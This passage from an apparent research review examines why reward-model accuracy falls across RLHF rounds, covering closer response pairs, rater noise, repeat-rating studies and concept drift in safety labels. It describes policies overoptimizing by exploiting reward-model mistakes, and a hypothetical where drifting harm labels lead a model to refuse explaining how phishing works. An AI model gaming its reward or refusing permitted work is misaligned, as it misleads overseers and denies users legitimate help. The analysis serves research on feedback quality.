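As Ackermann and colleagues point out, two rounds always overlap in theory, because a language model gives every possible response some probability. In practice, two rounds of 50,000 comparisons will share almost no long responses.

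Matching pairs on a few features, such as topic, length and reward score, would create more overlap, and Cai and colleagues allow for this. But any difference the features miss would then look like a change in labelling. If the new policy's mistakes were subtler than the old one's and no feature recorded subtlety, raters who had only failed to spot mistakes would appear to have become more tolerant of them. Having today's raters judge a few hundred of the old pairs avoids this problem.

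### Closer pairs and the accuracy ceiling

Even a perfect reward model becomes less accurate as the responses in each pair become closer in quality. Suppose every response has a true reward and raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Call the difference between the two true rewards the gap. A predictor that knows the true rewards will always pick the better response, and it will be right with probability sigmoid(|gap|). If gaps follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation s, averaging that probability over all pairs gives the accuracy ceiling:

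| Spread of the gaps (s) | Accuracy ceiling | Pairs with a gap under 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | 74% | 25% |
| 1.19 | 70% | 33% |
| 0.96 | 67% | 40% |

When the gap in quality between two responses is under 0.5, raters pick the better one at most 62% of the time. For the overall rate to fall from 74% to 67% while every rater judges exactly as before, the spread of the gaps has to shrink by a little under 40%.

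Anthropic's best-of-k sampling, usually with 16 candidates, could have shrunk the gaps in its second set by about that much. If response quality for a given prompt followed a normal distribution, and a perfect reward model picked the best of 16 for each side of the pair, the spread of the gaps would shrink to about 54% of its original size, because the best of 16 varies much less than a random response. The ceiling would then fall from 74% to about 65%.

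Real reward models select less well. If a reward model's scores correlated at about 0.77 with true quality, the ceiling would fall to 70%, Anthropic's figure for the second set. The correlation was chosen to produce that figure, so the match is not evidence that this is what happened. The calculation does show that a moderately good reward model is enough to lower the ceiling to 70%.

These calculations assume that Anthropic's reward model was perfect, which it wasn't. With an imperfect model, even less shrinkage would probably cause a seven-point drop, since errors of a given size misorder more pairs when the gaps are small. Anthropic also removed the comparisons with the weakest preferences, so the remaining gaps were probably not normally distributed.

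Researchers have also seen pairs converge in *self-rewarding* training, where a language model writes responses, judges them and learns from its own choices. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses grow more alike over successive rounds. They can become so similar that the model has almost nothing left to learn from comparing the responses. But this setup doesn't isolate the effect of closer pairs, because the judge changes along with the writer.

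### Reversed labels can produce the same fall

Now suppose the pairs stay the same and the labels change. If a reward model has accuracy A and a share q of the labels are reversed at random, its new accuracy is

A − q(2A − 1).

When A is 74%, reversing 14.6% of the labels lowers accuracy to 67%. Reversing about one label in seven therefore lowers accuracy as much as shrinking the gaps by nearly 40%.

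The effect of reversed choices depends on whether raters make them independently or together. Careless raters might each click on the wrong response 15% of the time, on different pairs, while raters who have all received a new instruction might reverse their choices on the same 15% of pairs. The table compares these cases, using the same true rewards as before.

| What changed after round one | Old reward model's accuracy | How often two raters agree | Best possible accuracy after retraining |
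|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% | 65% | 74% |
| Pairs became closer | 67% | 58% | 67% |
| Raters independently reverse 15% of choices | 67% | 58% | 67% |
| All raters reverse the same 15% of pairs | 67% | 65% | 74% |

Agreement between raters can reveal a shared reversal, but neither agreement nor retraining can distinguish careless raters from pairs of responses that are closer in quality. Relabelling old pairs can distinguish them, because the old reward model would still agree with 74% of the new labels if only the pairs had changed, but with 67% if raters had become careless.

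The last row assumes that the shared reversal follows a pattern a reward model can learn, such as a new dislike of long apologies. Anthropic's 67% came from a reward model trained on all three sets, which could have learned any new pattern in the latest set. Closer pairs or noisier raters therefore fit Anthropic's figures more easily than a large shared change does, though conflicts between old and new labels could also have lowered the reward model's accuracy.

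### What a smaller data set costs

Anthropic's online set was also its smallest, half the size of the first. Bai and colleagues give a rough formula for how accuracy on helpfulness comparisons depends on size:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters in the reward model, not the mix of pairs, and D is the number of comparisons. The report doesn't give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, the loss from halving the data is 0.015 × 0.693, or about one percentage point. If the base is 10, the loss is about half a point.

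The online set's size might therefore explain one of the seven points. With the natural logarithm, size would explain all seven only if the set were about a hundred times smaller than the first, or around 400 comparisons.

The formula doesn't quite fit here, because it describes what happens when the whole training set grows. The final reward model must also have learned something about the online comparisons from the 96,000 earlier ones, which would reduce the effect of the online set's small size. Even if the model could learn about online responses only from the online set, while training on either earlier set helped fully with the other, the formula would put the online set about 2.2 points behind, and most of the fall would still need another explanation.

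### Unfamiliar responses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how much accuracy a reward model loses on unfamiliar responses. They tested a public reward model on OpenAI's summarization comparisons after translating the posts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German. They kept the original human labels.

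| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Unfamiliar responses caused a drop of 6.6 points, compared with only two for unfamiliar prompts. The drop from unfamiliar responses is more worrying for RLHF, because the responses change every time the policy does, even when the prompts come from the same source.

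The reward model also became more overconfident with translated summaries. When LeVine and colleagues instead replaced, inserted or deleted words at random, small changes to the responses lowered accuracy faster than confidence. Confidence fell as far as accuracy only when the text was badly garbled. A developer who relied on the reward model's confidence could therefore miss the early part of a decline in accuracy.

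Translation changes text much more crudely than a new policy's style does, and it may sometimes alter which summary is better. The result also applies most directly to an old reward model tested on new responses, as with Meta's social chatbots, and less directly to Anthropic's final reward model.

Ackermann and colleagues show the effect in a toy problem without language. A "response" is a point on a square, and a fixed function gives each point its true reward. The function has many small peaks, and the reward model is a tiny neural network that can capture only part of its shape. The network is trained on points near the center, where the first policy operates, and it ranks those points well. As the policy moves away, the network's accuracy drops quickly, and the policy's true reward rises and then falls.

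They then retrained the network on the same old labels, giving more weight to points that the current policy was likely to choose. Accuracy near the policy recovered, and after three rounds the policy was close to the best possible. The old labels were correct throughout. Accuracy had dropped because the small network had used its limited capacity to fit the wrong part of the square.

Their experiments with language models are less clear. In the main one, a one-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts, and a fixed reward model replaced human raters. Standard training produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. The reweighting method raised this to 73.6% with no new labels. But the method also penalized the policy for moving away from the previous policy instead of the original one. In a separate single-run test, standard training scored 59.6%, this change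 alone scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain in that test therefore didn't depend on correcting the reward model.

The reweighting was also very mild. To keep the weights from varying too much, the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.014. The reward model was therefore retrained on almost the same mixture as before, so the correction probably contributed little.

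A reward doesn't always become less accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model using scores from an AI judge and checked every answer against an answer key that neither the judge nor the policy saw. Across the 25,600 answers in each run, the gap between the judge's scores and the truth stayed flat, and the average score never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Questions with an answer key may be an easier case than open-ended conversation, but the result shows that developers have to measure how much accuracy a reward loses on unfamiliar responses instead of assuming a loss.

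### Four rounds with one unchanging judge

Wolf and colleagues ran the most complete simulation of iterated RLHF. They used AlpacaFarm, a public collection of 52,000 instructions for testing RLHF methods. A "gold" reward model with seven billion parameters took the place of the human rater, and its weights stayed fixed throughout. The reward models trained on its choices had 70 million parameters in most experiments and 160 million in others, and the policy had 410 million.

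Each of the four rounds used 1,000 new comparisons and 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions during training and repeated nearly every setup with eight random seeds.

They tracked how far each policy had moved from the original policy using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In the first round, the policy's gold score initially rose, but beyond a divergence of about 200 it collapsed to below zero because the policy had learned to exploit the small reward model's mistakes. Researchers call this overoptimization.

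The reward model learned the judge's preferences, and the policy produced more of what the reward model scored highly, but the judge then judged the result unfavorably. The judge was the same file on disk throughout, so its preferences had not changed. If people had been judging, a developer might reasonably have wondered whether the raters had changed.

In later rounds, the gold and learned scores moved closer together, and policies trained in the fourth round kept positive gold scores even far from the starting point. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method the researchers tried.

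Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200. Training on only the latest round, or on a sample drawn equally from each round, did somewhat worse. But the full set was also larger, with 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round against 1,000 for each alternative. The equal sample is a fairer test of whether old comparisons remain useful, and it did slightly better than the latest round alone. So with a judge that never changes, comparisons from earlier policies were about as useful as the same number of new ones.

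Combining old and new reward models helped less than pooling the data. Averaging their scores or weights did about as well as using the newest model alone. By the fourth round, though, averaging the larger reward models' scores, or taking the lowest score, worked nearly as well as pooling the data.

The starting point for each new policy mattered more. Restarting from the original policy each time was safest. Continuing from the latest policy was worst, because a policy that had overoptimized badly in one round couldn't recover in the next. In those runs, average gold scores stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending earlier policies gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

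A developer who kept training the same policy could therefore see the judge's ratings of it fall, even while collecting fresh comparisons every round. The developer might blame inconsistent raters when the problem came from where training started.

The study measures scores, not reward-model accuracy in each round, so it doesn't show how many points accuracy would fall with an unchanging judge. Its models were also much smaller than Anthropic's, and 1,000 comparisons per round is very few. Small reward models trained on little data probably make more exploitable mistakes than large ones.

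Wolf and colleagues also consider whether repeated rounds should eventually produce a stable reward model, meaning one that would stay the same after training a policy against it, collecting new comparisons and retraining. Known mathematical results guarantee steady progress toward a stable reward model only if a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning doesn't ensure this, since a slight change in reward can make a very different response the best one. Reward models may therefore keep changing from round to round even when the underlying preferences stay fixed.

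### When fresh comparisons are worth more

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a nine-billion-parameter model and replaced human raters with a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. For each pair of responses, the simulator computed two rewards, converted them into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and used that probability to draw the choice at random. The same pair could therefore get different labels at different times, as it could from a person, but the probabilities never changed.

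They compared four schedules:

- **Offline:** every response comes from the original policy, and the developer trains one reward model at the end.
- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 choices, the developer retrains the reward model on everything so far, trains a new policy and uses it for the next round.
- **Online:** the reward model and policy both change a little after every 64 choices.
- **Information-directed:** like online, but the system asks about the pair of responses whose outcome it is most uncertain about.

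The periodic schedule most resembles the rounds that developers describe. All three alternatives beat the offline schedule with the same number of choices. The information-directed version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training with 200,000. Part of this gain came from choosing informative pairs and from other improvements to the algorithm, rather than from fresh responses.

As in Meta's experiment with newer prompts, the gain doesn't mean that the old labels were out of date, because the simulator's standards never changed.

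The way a system selects pairs could also change reward-model accuracy. Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking whether a comment is positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which any rater would find hard to choose between. The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Replacing the first kind of pair with the second should make choices more consistent. But the system also selects pairs for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain, and the model should be less accurate than usual on those. If a developer switched to this method between rounds, accuracy could rise or fall without any change in the raters or even in the policy. The paper reports how often each policy beat the original, not accuracy by round, so it doesn't show which effect would be larger.

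### What an unchanging judge leaves open

A judge that never changes can still judge some kinds of response badly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which also used a learned gold judge, warns that the judge's preferences "can also change with its inputs". A gold model might reward accuracy in an early policy's plain answers, then score a later policy's answers too highly because they sound confident. Some of the mismatch between reward models and gold judges in these simulations could therefore come from the gold judges' mistakes on unfamiliar responses.

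The same paper found that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set can be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. One version of the paper's AI judge, with an accuracy of 79.2%, trained a better policy than a later, more accurate version. The researchers suggest that the later version may have learned patterns that worked on familiar data and failed on the policy's new responses, but they didn't establish the cause.

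The calculations and simulations also all assume that preferences stay fixed, but a developer would want to find out whether they do. They show that accuracy can fall, an old reward model can fail and fresh comparisons can be worth more even when preferences don't change. Real preferences may also have changed, and the accuracy figures could look the same either way.

Simulations could help more with this if researchers replaced the gold model with a slightly different one partway through, for example after the second round, and checked which of a developer's usual statistics shifted in response. Neither Wolf and colleagues nor Asghari and colleagues ran this test, which would show how large a real change in preferences could be before it became visible in accuracy by round.

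## Studies that ask raters the same question twice

The most direct way to look for a change in preferences is to ask a rater to judge the same comparison again. The prompt and responses are identical, so covariate shift can't explain a different choice. If the instructions and interface also stay the same, the main remaining explanations are ordinary inconsistency, a change in how carefully the rater works, and a change in what the rater prefers.

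Few researchers have asked raters to judge the same language-model responses twice. In published tests, the two ratings are minutes, days or at most a few weeks apart, and no test seems to cover the months that can separate two rounds of data collection.

### How often people repeat a choice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives one of the few direct figures on how often raters repeat their choices. Participants compared two model-written responses to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%.

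Participants who had called a response "much better" preferred it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their reward model only on the "much better" comparisons. It predicted 72.8% of them correctly, close to the 74% rate at which participants repeated such choices.

Three days is a short time for tastes to change, so most of the 24 changed answers were probably noise. Some may not have been reversals, since a move to "about the same" would also count as a change.

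Noise like this lowers the accuracy ceiling. If a rater picks their usual favorite with probability 0.8 each time, they will repeat a choice 68% of the time, as in the study, and the ceiling is 80%. If some pairs are clearer than others, the same repeat rate implies a lower ceiling, between 68% and 80%. Anthropic's accuracies of 67% to 74% don't look low by that standard, though they come from different people and different pairs.

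Raters can repeat some judgments more easily than others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how alike two responses were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again much later in the opposite order. Every second rating was within one point of the first. On a five-point preference scale, though, a one-point change can turn "slightly better" into "about the same".

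### Flips that cancel and flips that don't

A low repeat rate is not evidence of drift, because inconsistent raters change their choices in both directions. Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs, each with a cautious response and a direct one, and choose the cautious one with probability 0.8. Months later they judge the same pairs again. If the probability is still 0.8, about 160 choices will switch from cautious to direct (1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2) and about 160 from direct to cautious (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), so the total number of cautious choices will stay about the same. This is true for any probability, as long as it is the same both times.

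If the probability of choosing the cautious response has dropped from 0.8 to 0.7, about 240 of 1,000 choices switch from cautious to direct (1,000 × 0.8 × 0.3), and about 140 switch the other way (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.7).

| | Same choice | Cautious to direct | Direct to cautious | Cautious wins, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 680 | 160 | 160 | 800 |
| Drift | 620 | 240 | 140 | 700 |

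The repeat rate falls only from 68% to 62%, but flips in one direction now clearly outnumber flips in the other. McNemar's test, the standard check for this imbalance, compares the two counts and ignores the choices that stayed the same. An imbalance this large is very unlikely to be chance with 1,000 repeats, but with 75 the expected flips would be about 18 in one direction and 10 or 11 in the other, which could easily be chance. A developer would need about 300 repeats for an 80% chance of detecting this ten-point drift, and about 3,000 for a three-point drift.

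Lopsided flips don't prove that preferences have changed, since carelessness can cause them too. If raters start clicking at random on a third of the pairs, their chance of choosing the cautious response also falls from 80% to 70%. A developer could distinguish the two causes by including pairs in which the cautious response usually loses. This table shows how often raters choose it:

| | Pairs it usually wins | Pairs it usually loses |
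|---|---|---|
| First time | 80% | 20% |
| Later, if a third of choices are random | 70% | 30% |
| Later, if raters like caution less | 70% | 13% |

Careless rating pulls both figures toward 50%, while a change in raters' taste moves both in the same direction. In the last row, the cautious response's reward is lowered by the same amount in every pair. The developer should sort the pairs into these two groups using other people's labels. If it sorted them by each rater's own first choice, noise alone would make the second choices look closer to evenly split.

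### The repeats in PRISM

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels don't record a preference at all. Part of their evidence comes from people who scored the same response twice in PRISM, a public dataset. For PRISM, 1,500 people chatted with 21 language models and scored the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). The interface recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100. Raters didn't see these numbers, and nobody told them what makes a response good.

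Ghafouri and colleagues started with 683 pairs in which the same person had scored near-identical items. They kept the 136 pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points. Requiring identical prompts left 135, requiring identical responses left 65, and requiring the same model left 44. In these 44 cases, the two scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted the cases into four types:

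| Type | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no stable view behind the score | 25 | 57% | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: a view formed on the spot | 14 | 32% | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misread or misunderstood | 4 | 9% | A response that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
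| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | A response agreeing with the user's view of people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

The 2% figure for genuine preferences doesn't apply to labels in general, because raters with settled tastes would give a response about the same score twice and so never enter the sample. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common each type is among all labels. The 136 out of 683, about 20%, can't be read as a rate of self-contradiction either, because in 70 of those 136 pairs the responses were not identical and may have deserved different scores.

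The classification also has no category for a settled view that changed between the two scores. The closest category is the last, which Ghafouri and colleagues use for people who haven't fully made up their minds. None of the 44 cases could therefore have been classified as a preference change, even if the rater's preference had changed.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified the cases by judgment. If they couldn't think of a plausible reason to like a response more or less, they generally called the scores a non-attitude. They put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, in that category, along with seven of the eight with factual content. They put none of the other 18 there, which involved opinions, values or specific tasks. They see this pattern as support for their categories, but they had used the content to assign the categories.

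The estimate of one case in 44 is also very imprecise, and the true share could be as high as about 12%. The cases may overlap too, because three scores for one greeting make three pairs, so a single rater may account for three of the 25 non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't seem to report how much time passed between the two scores. PRISM's data collection lasted a month, so the gap can't have been longer than that, and participants spent an average of only 70 minutes on the whole task. Sometimes there may have been no gap. From the second turn of each conversation, raters saw two responses from the same model to the same message, and a model can easily write the same short reply twice. Several of the published examples, such as a reply to someone's thanks for advice, look like they come from the middle of a conversation.

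Some raters may therefore have given different scores to identical responses on the same screen, perhaps because they assumed the responses differed. Four of the nine published PRISM examples also include a score of exactly 50, which could mean the rater never moved the slider. Neither paper confirms these possibilities. In any case, the PRISM repeats are evidence of noise over a short period and can't show drift between rounds months apart.

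### The same inconsistency with and without a shift

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether wording affects judgments, and their results illustrate the difference between noise and a lopsided change. They used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

Two of the prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app by reverse-engineering it. About 22% of raters gave them scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48 and 49. Two other prompts asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. About 24% of raters gave these scores more than 30 points apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. The two pairs had similar levels of inconsistency, but only the reactor pair had a large shift in one direction, which a developer would have missed by measuring only how often raters contradicted themselves.

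### Removing inconsistent raters

PluriHarms reports in its abstract that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts, but this result doesn't involve repeated questions.

Three AI models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much the rater's scores varied. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same size drawn from all of that rater's scores, and treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. They then split the raters at the median inconsistency, repeatedly drew panels of five from each half, and checked whether most of each panel scored each prompt above 50.

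A rater's scores can vary within a theme for good reasons. Someone who gives 20 to a question about how phishing works and 95 to a request for a phishing email will look less consistent than someone who gives both 95. Raters who score everything in a serious theme near the top of the scale will vary little, which may partly explain why the more consistent raters were also stricter, by 13.2 points on average.

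The abstract also says that filtering shifts average ratings by more than 13 points, but 13.2 is the difference between the two halves. Dropping one half shifts the overall average by only half that, about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% may also be too high. According to the paper's appendix, 17 labels flipped when panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 flipped when they came only from the less consistent half. Together these would be roughly 18.6% of 150 prompts. If the figure is that sum, removing inconsistent raters flips only the 17 labels, or about 11%.

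Even a smaller effect would matter when comparing rounds. If a developer starts screening out inconsistent raters partway through a project, the harm labels may become stricter without any rater changing their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering produces better reward models.

### A jump that hidden repeats missed

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) is a study of writing style that used hidden repeats. Two of the researchers, A1 and A2, each labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than" in research papers, marking the ones that annoyed them. They worked in two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 early items appeared again later among the new ones, without being flagged as repeats.

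A1 gave the same label on 61 of the 80 repeats. Three labels changed to "annoying" and four changed from it, so these changes nearly cancelled out. A2 gave the same label on 67 repeats. Two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, which is too few to show a trend. A2 used "annoying" at a steady rate within each batch, but between the batches the rate rose from 5.6% to 10.0% of the uses in 2026 papers. The difference is about two standard errors, so it could still be due to chance.

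The repeats couldn't have revealed this jump, because each item was repeated within the same batch. The researchers could see it only because both batches included uses from 2026 papers, which let them compare A2's rate for those papers between the two batches. RLHF rounds don't usually allow that comparison, since each round contains responses from a new policy. To detect a jump between rounds, a developer would have to include old comparisons in the new round, as with an anchor set.

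The team had analyzed the first batch before labelling the second, so A2 may have learned what to look for. Experiments that vary what raters have seen test that explanation better. A1 reported becoming more annoyed over time, but A1's rate for 2026 papers was about 11.5% in both batches, then rose to 18% in a later session.

### Learning, tiredness and strain

Some changed labels are improvements. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled the same texts for techniques of social influence before and after a long stretch of similar work. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44 (0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers note that perfect agreement would have ruled out any gain in competence. Experts also agreed with one another slightly more the second time, so some of their changes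 may have come from learning.

If raters learn the same thing, their labels should become more alike. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, higher than the correlation between either annotator's new and original scores. They may have moved toward a shared standard. But the sample seems to have included many texts on which they had sharply disagreed at first, and annotators would tend to correct careless scores on a second try.

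Over several months, a person may keep noticing the same things but interpret them differently. Shvets (2026) reports in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* that an expert reader twice divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story. The divisions stayed in much the same places, but the labels changed in every myth. Raters might similarly keep spotting the same flaws in responses but weigh them differently, though one reader of ancient myths is weak evidence for that.

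Tired raters are a particular problem for hidden repeats, which often come late in a session. Attention checks may not catch this fatigue. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, nine of the image annotators whose accuracy dropped sharply had passed such checks. The paper also cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. A developer could reduce this problem by having raters judge the old comparisons at the same point in a session as the first time.

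Emotional strain could affect labels too, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no human data yet. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from workers who moderate harmful content or label it for safety. If the same people also compare ordinary responses, the strain might affect those choices. They propose checking the writing of publicly available models for traces of strain, such as how quickly and strongly a response offers emotional validation, but that style could have many other causes. A more direct test would have the same people judge the same pairs after a week of safety labelling and again after a week off, with half of them doing it in the opposite order. If strain pushes choices in one direction, then among the pairs judged differently, the choices made after safety labelling should lean that way.

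### What it would take to collect repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items or dates needed for this kind of analysis. They recommend that repeats make up 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. In their example, 5% repeats add 500 labels at $0.50 each, or $250 on a $5,000 budget.

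Raters might get through 20 items in under an hour, so repeats that close together would mainly measure noise. But 500 repeats would be enough to detect a ten-point drift if the same raters judged them in two rounds. Detecting a three-point drift would take about six times as many. The developer would also need to retain its raters between rounds and record who made each choice.

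## Studies of whether exposure to models moves raters' standards

Published repeat tests span days or weeks, so they can't show whether raters change over the months that may separate two rounds. Raters could well change, since someone who reads responses from steadily improving models may come to expect more, tire of a style they once liked, or start to see harm in answers they used to accept. Psychologists have studied similar effects in how people judge colored dots and faces, and some recent studies test for them in people who use AI systems.

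The definition used so far would count any change in ratings as preference change if the rater, the instructions and the care taken stay the same. But only some of these changes involve a change in what the person wants. Maria, the film viewer, might stop enjoying thrillers. Or she might spend a week watching masterpieces at a festival and then give an ordinary thriller three stars instead of four, though she'd still pick it over the same romance. Her reference point, the standard she judges films against, has moved. Or a friend who edits films might teach her to spot clumsy cuts, which she would always have disliked if she had noticed them.

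These changes would affect a rater's labels differently:

| | Rating of an old response | Choice between two old responses | Would it reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in what the rater wants | May change | Changes | Only if tastes change again |
| Shifted reference point | Changes | Mostly stays the same | Probably, once the rater sees the earlier mix of responses again |
| Learning to notice flaws | Falls if the response has the flaw | Changes if only one response has the flaw | Unlikely |

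### Rare harms and wider definitions

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. That share then stayed at 50% for one group and fell in steps to 6% for the other. By the end, the group shown fewer blue dots was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the other group's judgments had hardly changed.

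Six more experiments varied the design:

| Experiment | Students analyzed | What changed | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Blue dots became rare | Widened |
| 2 | 39 | The same, after a clear warning | Widened |
| 3 | 91 | The same, with some students told to stay consistent | Widened |
| 4 | 37 | Blue dots became rare, suddenly for some students | Widened |
| 5 | 22 | Blue dots became common | Narrowed |
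| 6 | 48 | Threatening faces became rare | Widened |
| 7 | 84 | Unethical research proposals became rare | Widened |

In the third experiment, some students also heard that the five most consistent among them would each win $10. The category still widened.

The last experiment is the closest to safety labelling. Students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short study proposals. The researchers had used ratings from members of the public to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause it. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students became more likely to reject the ambiguous ones.

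All the participants were Harvard students, and the first experiment had only about ten in each group, although each student made 1,000 judgments. Other researchers have since found the effect with colors, but less reliably with other material. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, estimated from a pilot that the effect was medium-sized, at about 0.6 standard deviations. They then repeated the dot experiment online with 51 people. Without feedback, "blue" widened as before. When the researchers told people after every dot whether they were right, "blue" narrowed instead.

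Their explanation is that people without feedback notice that they keep answering "not blue" and may suspect they are missing some blue ones. People given feedback notice instead that most of their mistakes are false alarms, so they say "blue" less. In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had already had a session with feedback didn't widen the category, even after the feedback stopped.

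In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested 25 novices and 21 medical professionals on images of blood cells. When abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20% of the images, neither group significantly widened its idea of "abnormal" without feedback, perhaps partly because the drop was smaller than in the dot experiments. With feedback, both groups narrowed it. They also review three studies in which people without feedback judged whether two photographs showed the same person. One found a shift toward the rarer answer, one a small shift, and one no shift.

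Albrecht and Spektor (2025) add in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that the effect seems to occur when people judge women's bodies but not men's. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, an entry on a website that coordinates replications, is a researcher's call for collaborators to repeat the 2018 experiments.

Most of this evidence fits a shifted reference point better than a change in what people want. Judgments moved within a single session and moved the other way when blue dots became common. Albrecht and Spektor describe one explanation, range-frequency theory, in which people judge an item by its position among recently seen items. When the clear cases become rare, an ambiguous item ranks higher among the rest. They report that widening the range of the rare category, so that ambiguous items keep their relative position, reduces or removes the effect. They also say it is unclear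 whether the change lasts once the mix of items returns to normal.

### How this could tighten safety labels

Suppose raters mark each response as harmful or safe, and training then makes the model safer.

1. In an early round, a rater sees 300 clearly harmful responses, 300 borderline ones and 300 harmless ones. She marks all the clearly harmful ones and 40% of the borderline ones as harmful, or 420 in total.
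2. The developer trains a safer model. In the next round, she sees only 40 clearly harmful responses, along with 430 borderline and 430 harmless ones.
3. By her old standard, she would mark 212 as harmful. But the borderline responses are now among the worst she sees, and she marks 60% of them as harmful, for a total of 298.
4. The developer concludes that harmful responses have fallen by 29%, when by the old standard they have fallen by about 50%. The next model also learns to avoid 86 responses that she would previously have accepted.
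5. That model produces fewer borderline responses, so milder ones take their place at the bad end of the range, and the cycle repeats.

After several rounds, the model might refuse to explain how phishing emails fool people, even though nobody ever decided that it should.

Applying these results to raters relies on analogy, because no published experiment seems to have varied how often raters see harmful responses from language models and then measured how they judge borderline ones. Raters also have written guidelines, which the students judging dots in the 2018 experiments did not. A definition of harm with worked examples should keep standards more stable than the word "blue" does. But warnings and instructions did not stop the shift in those experiments.

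Feedback could have the opposite effect, since raters who regularly learn which of their labels were wrong might call fewer borderline responses harmful as real harms become rare. In the experiments, however, people got feedback on every item, while audits like OpenAI's check only a sample of labels. Developers also ask raters to provoke harmful answers, which keeps harmful responses more common in the labelling task than in ordinary use.

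A developer could guard against the effect by mixing old harmful responses into each new round to keep the share of harmful responses constant. Zamaraeva and colleagues took a similar precaution in their study of the phrase "rather than". Their second batch contained mostly recent papers, but they kept some from 2019 because a category's share can change how readily annotators apply it.

### Criteria that change during grading

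People who grade model outputs also revise their criteria as they go, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls criteria drift. In the study, nine people with experience building language-model products tried EvalGen, a tool that suggests automatic checks and compares them with a person's own grades. The default task was to pick out up to three well-known people, organizations or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

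Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first required every entity to be a proper noun, then wanted to require only that most were. Another saw that the model sometimes turned hashtags into ordinary names, such as "#Nike" into "Nike", and had to decide whether that was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

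The researchers observed these changes in transcripts and notes but did not measure them. They didn't have participants grade the same outputs again later, so the number of grades that would have changed is unknown. The study also can't show how common the behavior is, because its participants were nine volunteers recruited through Twitter.

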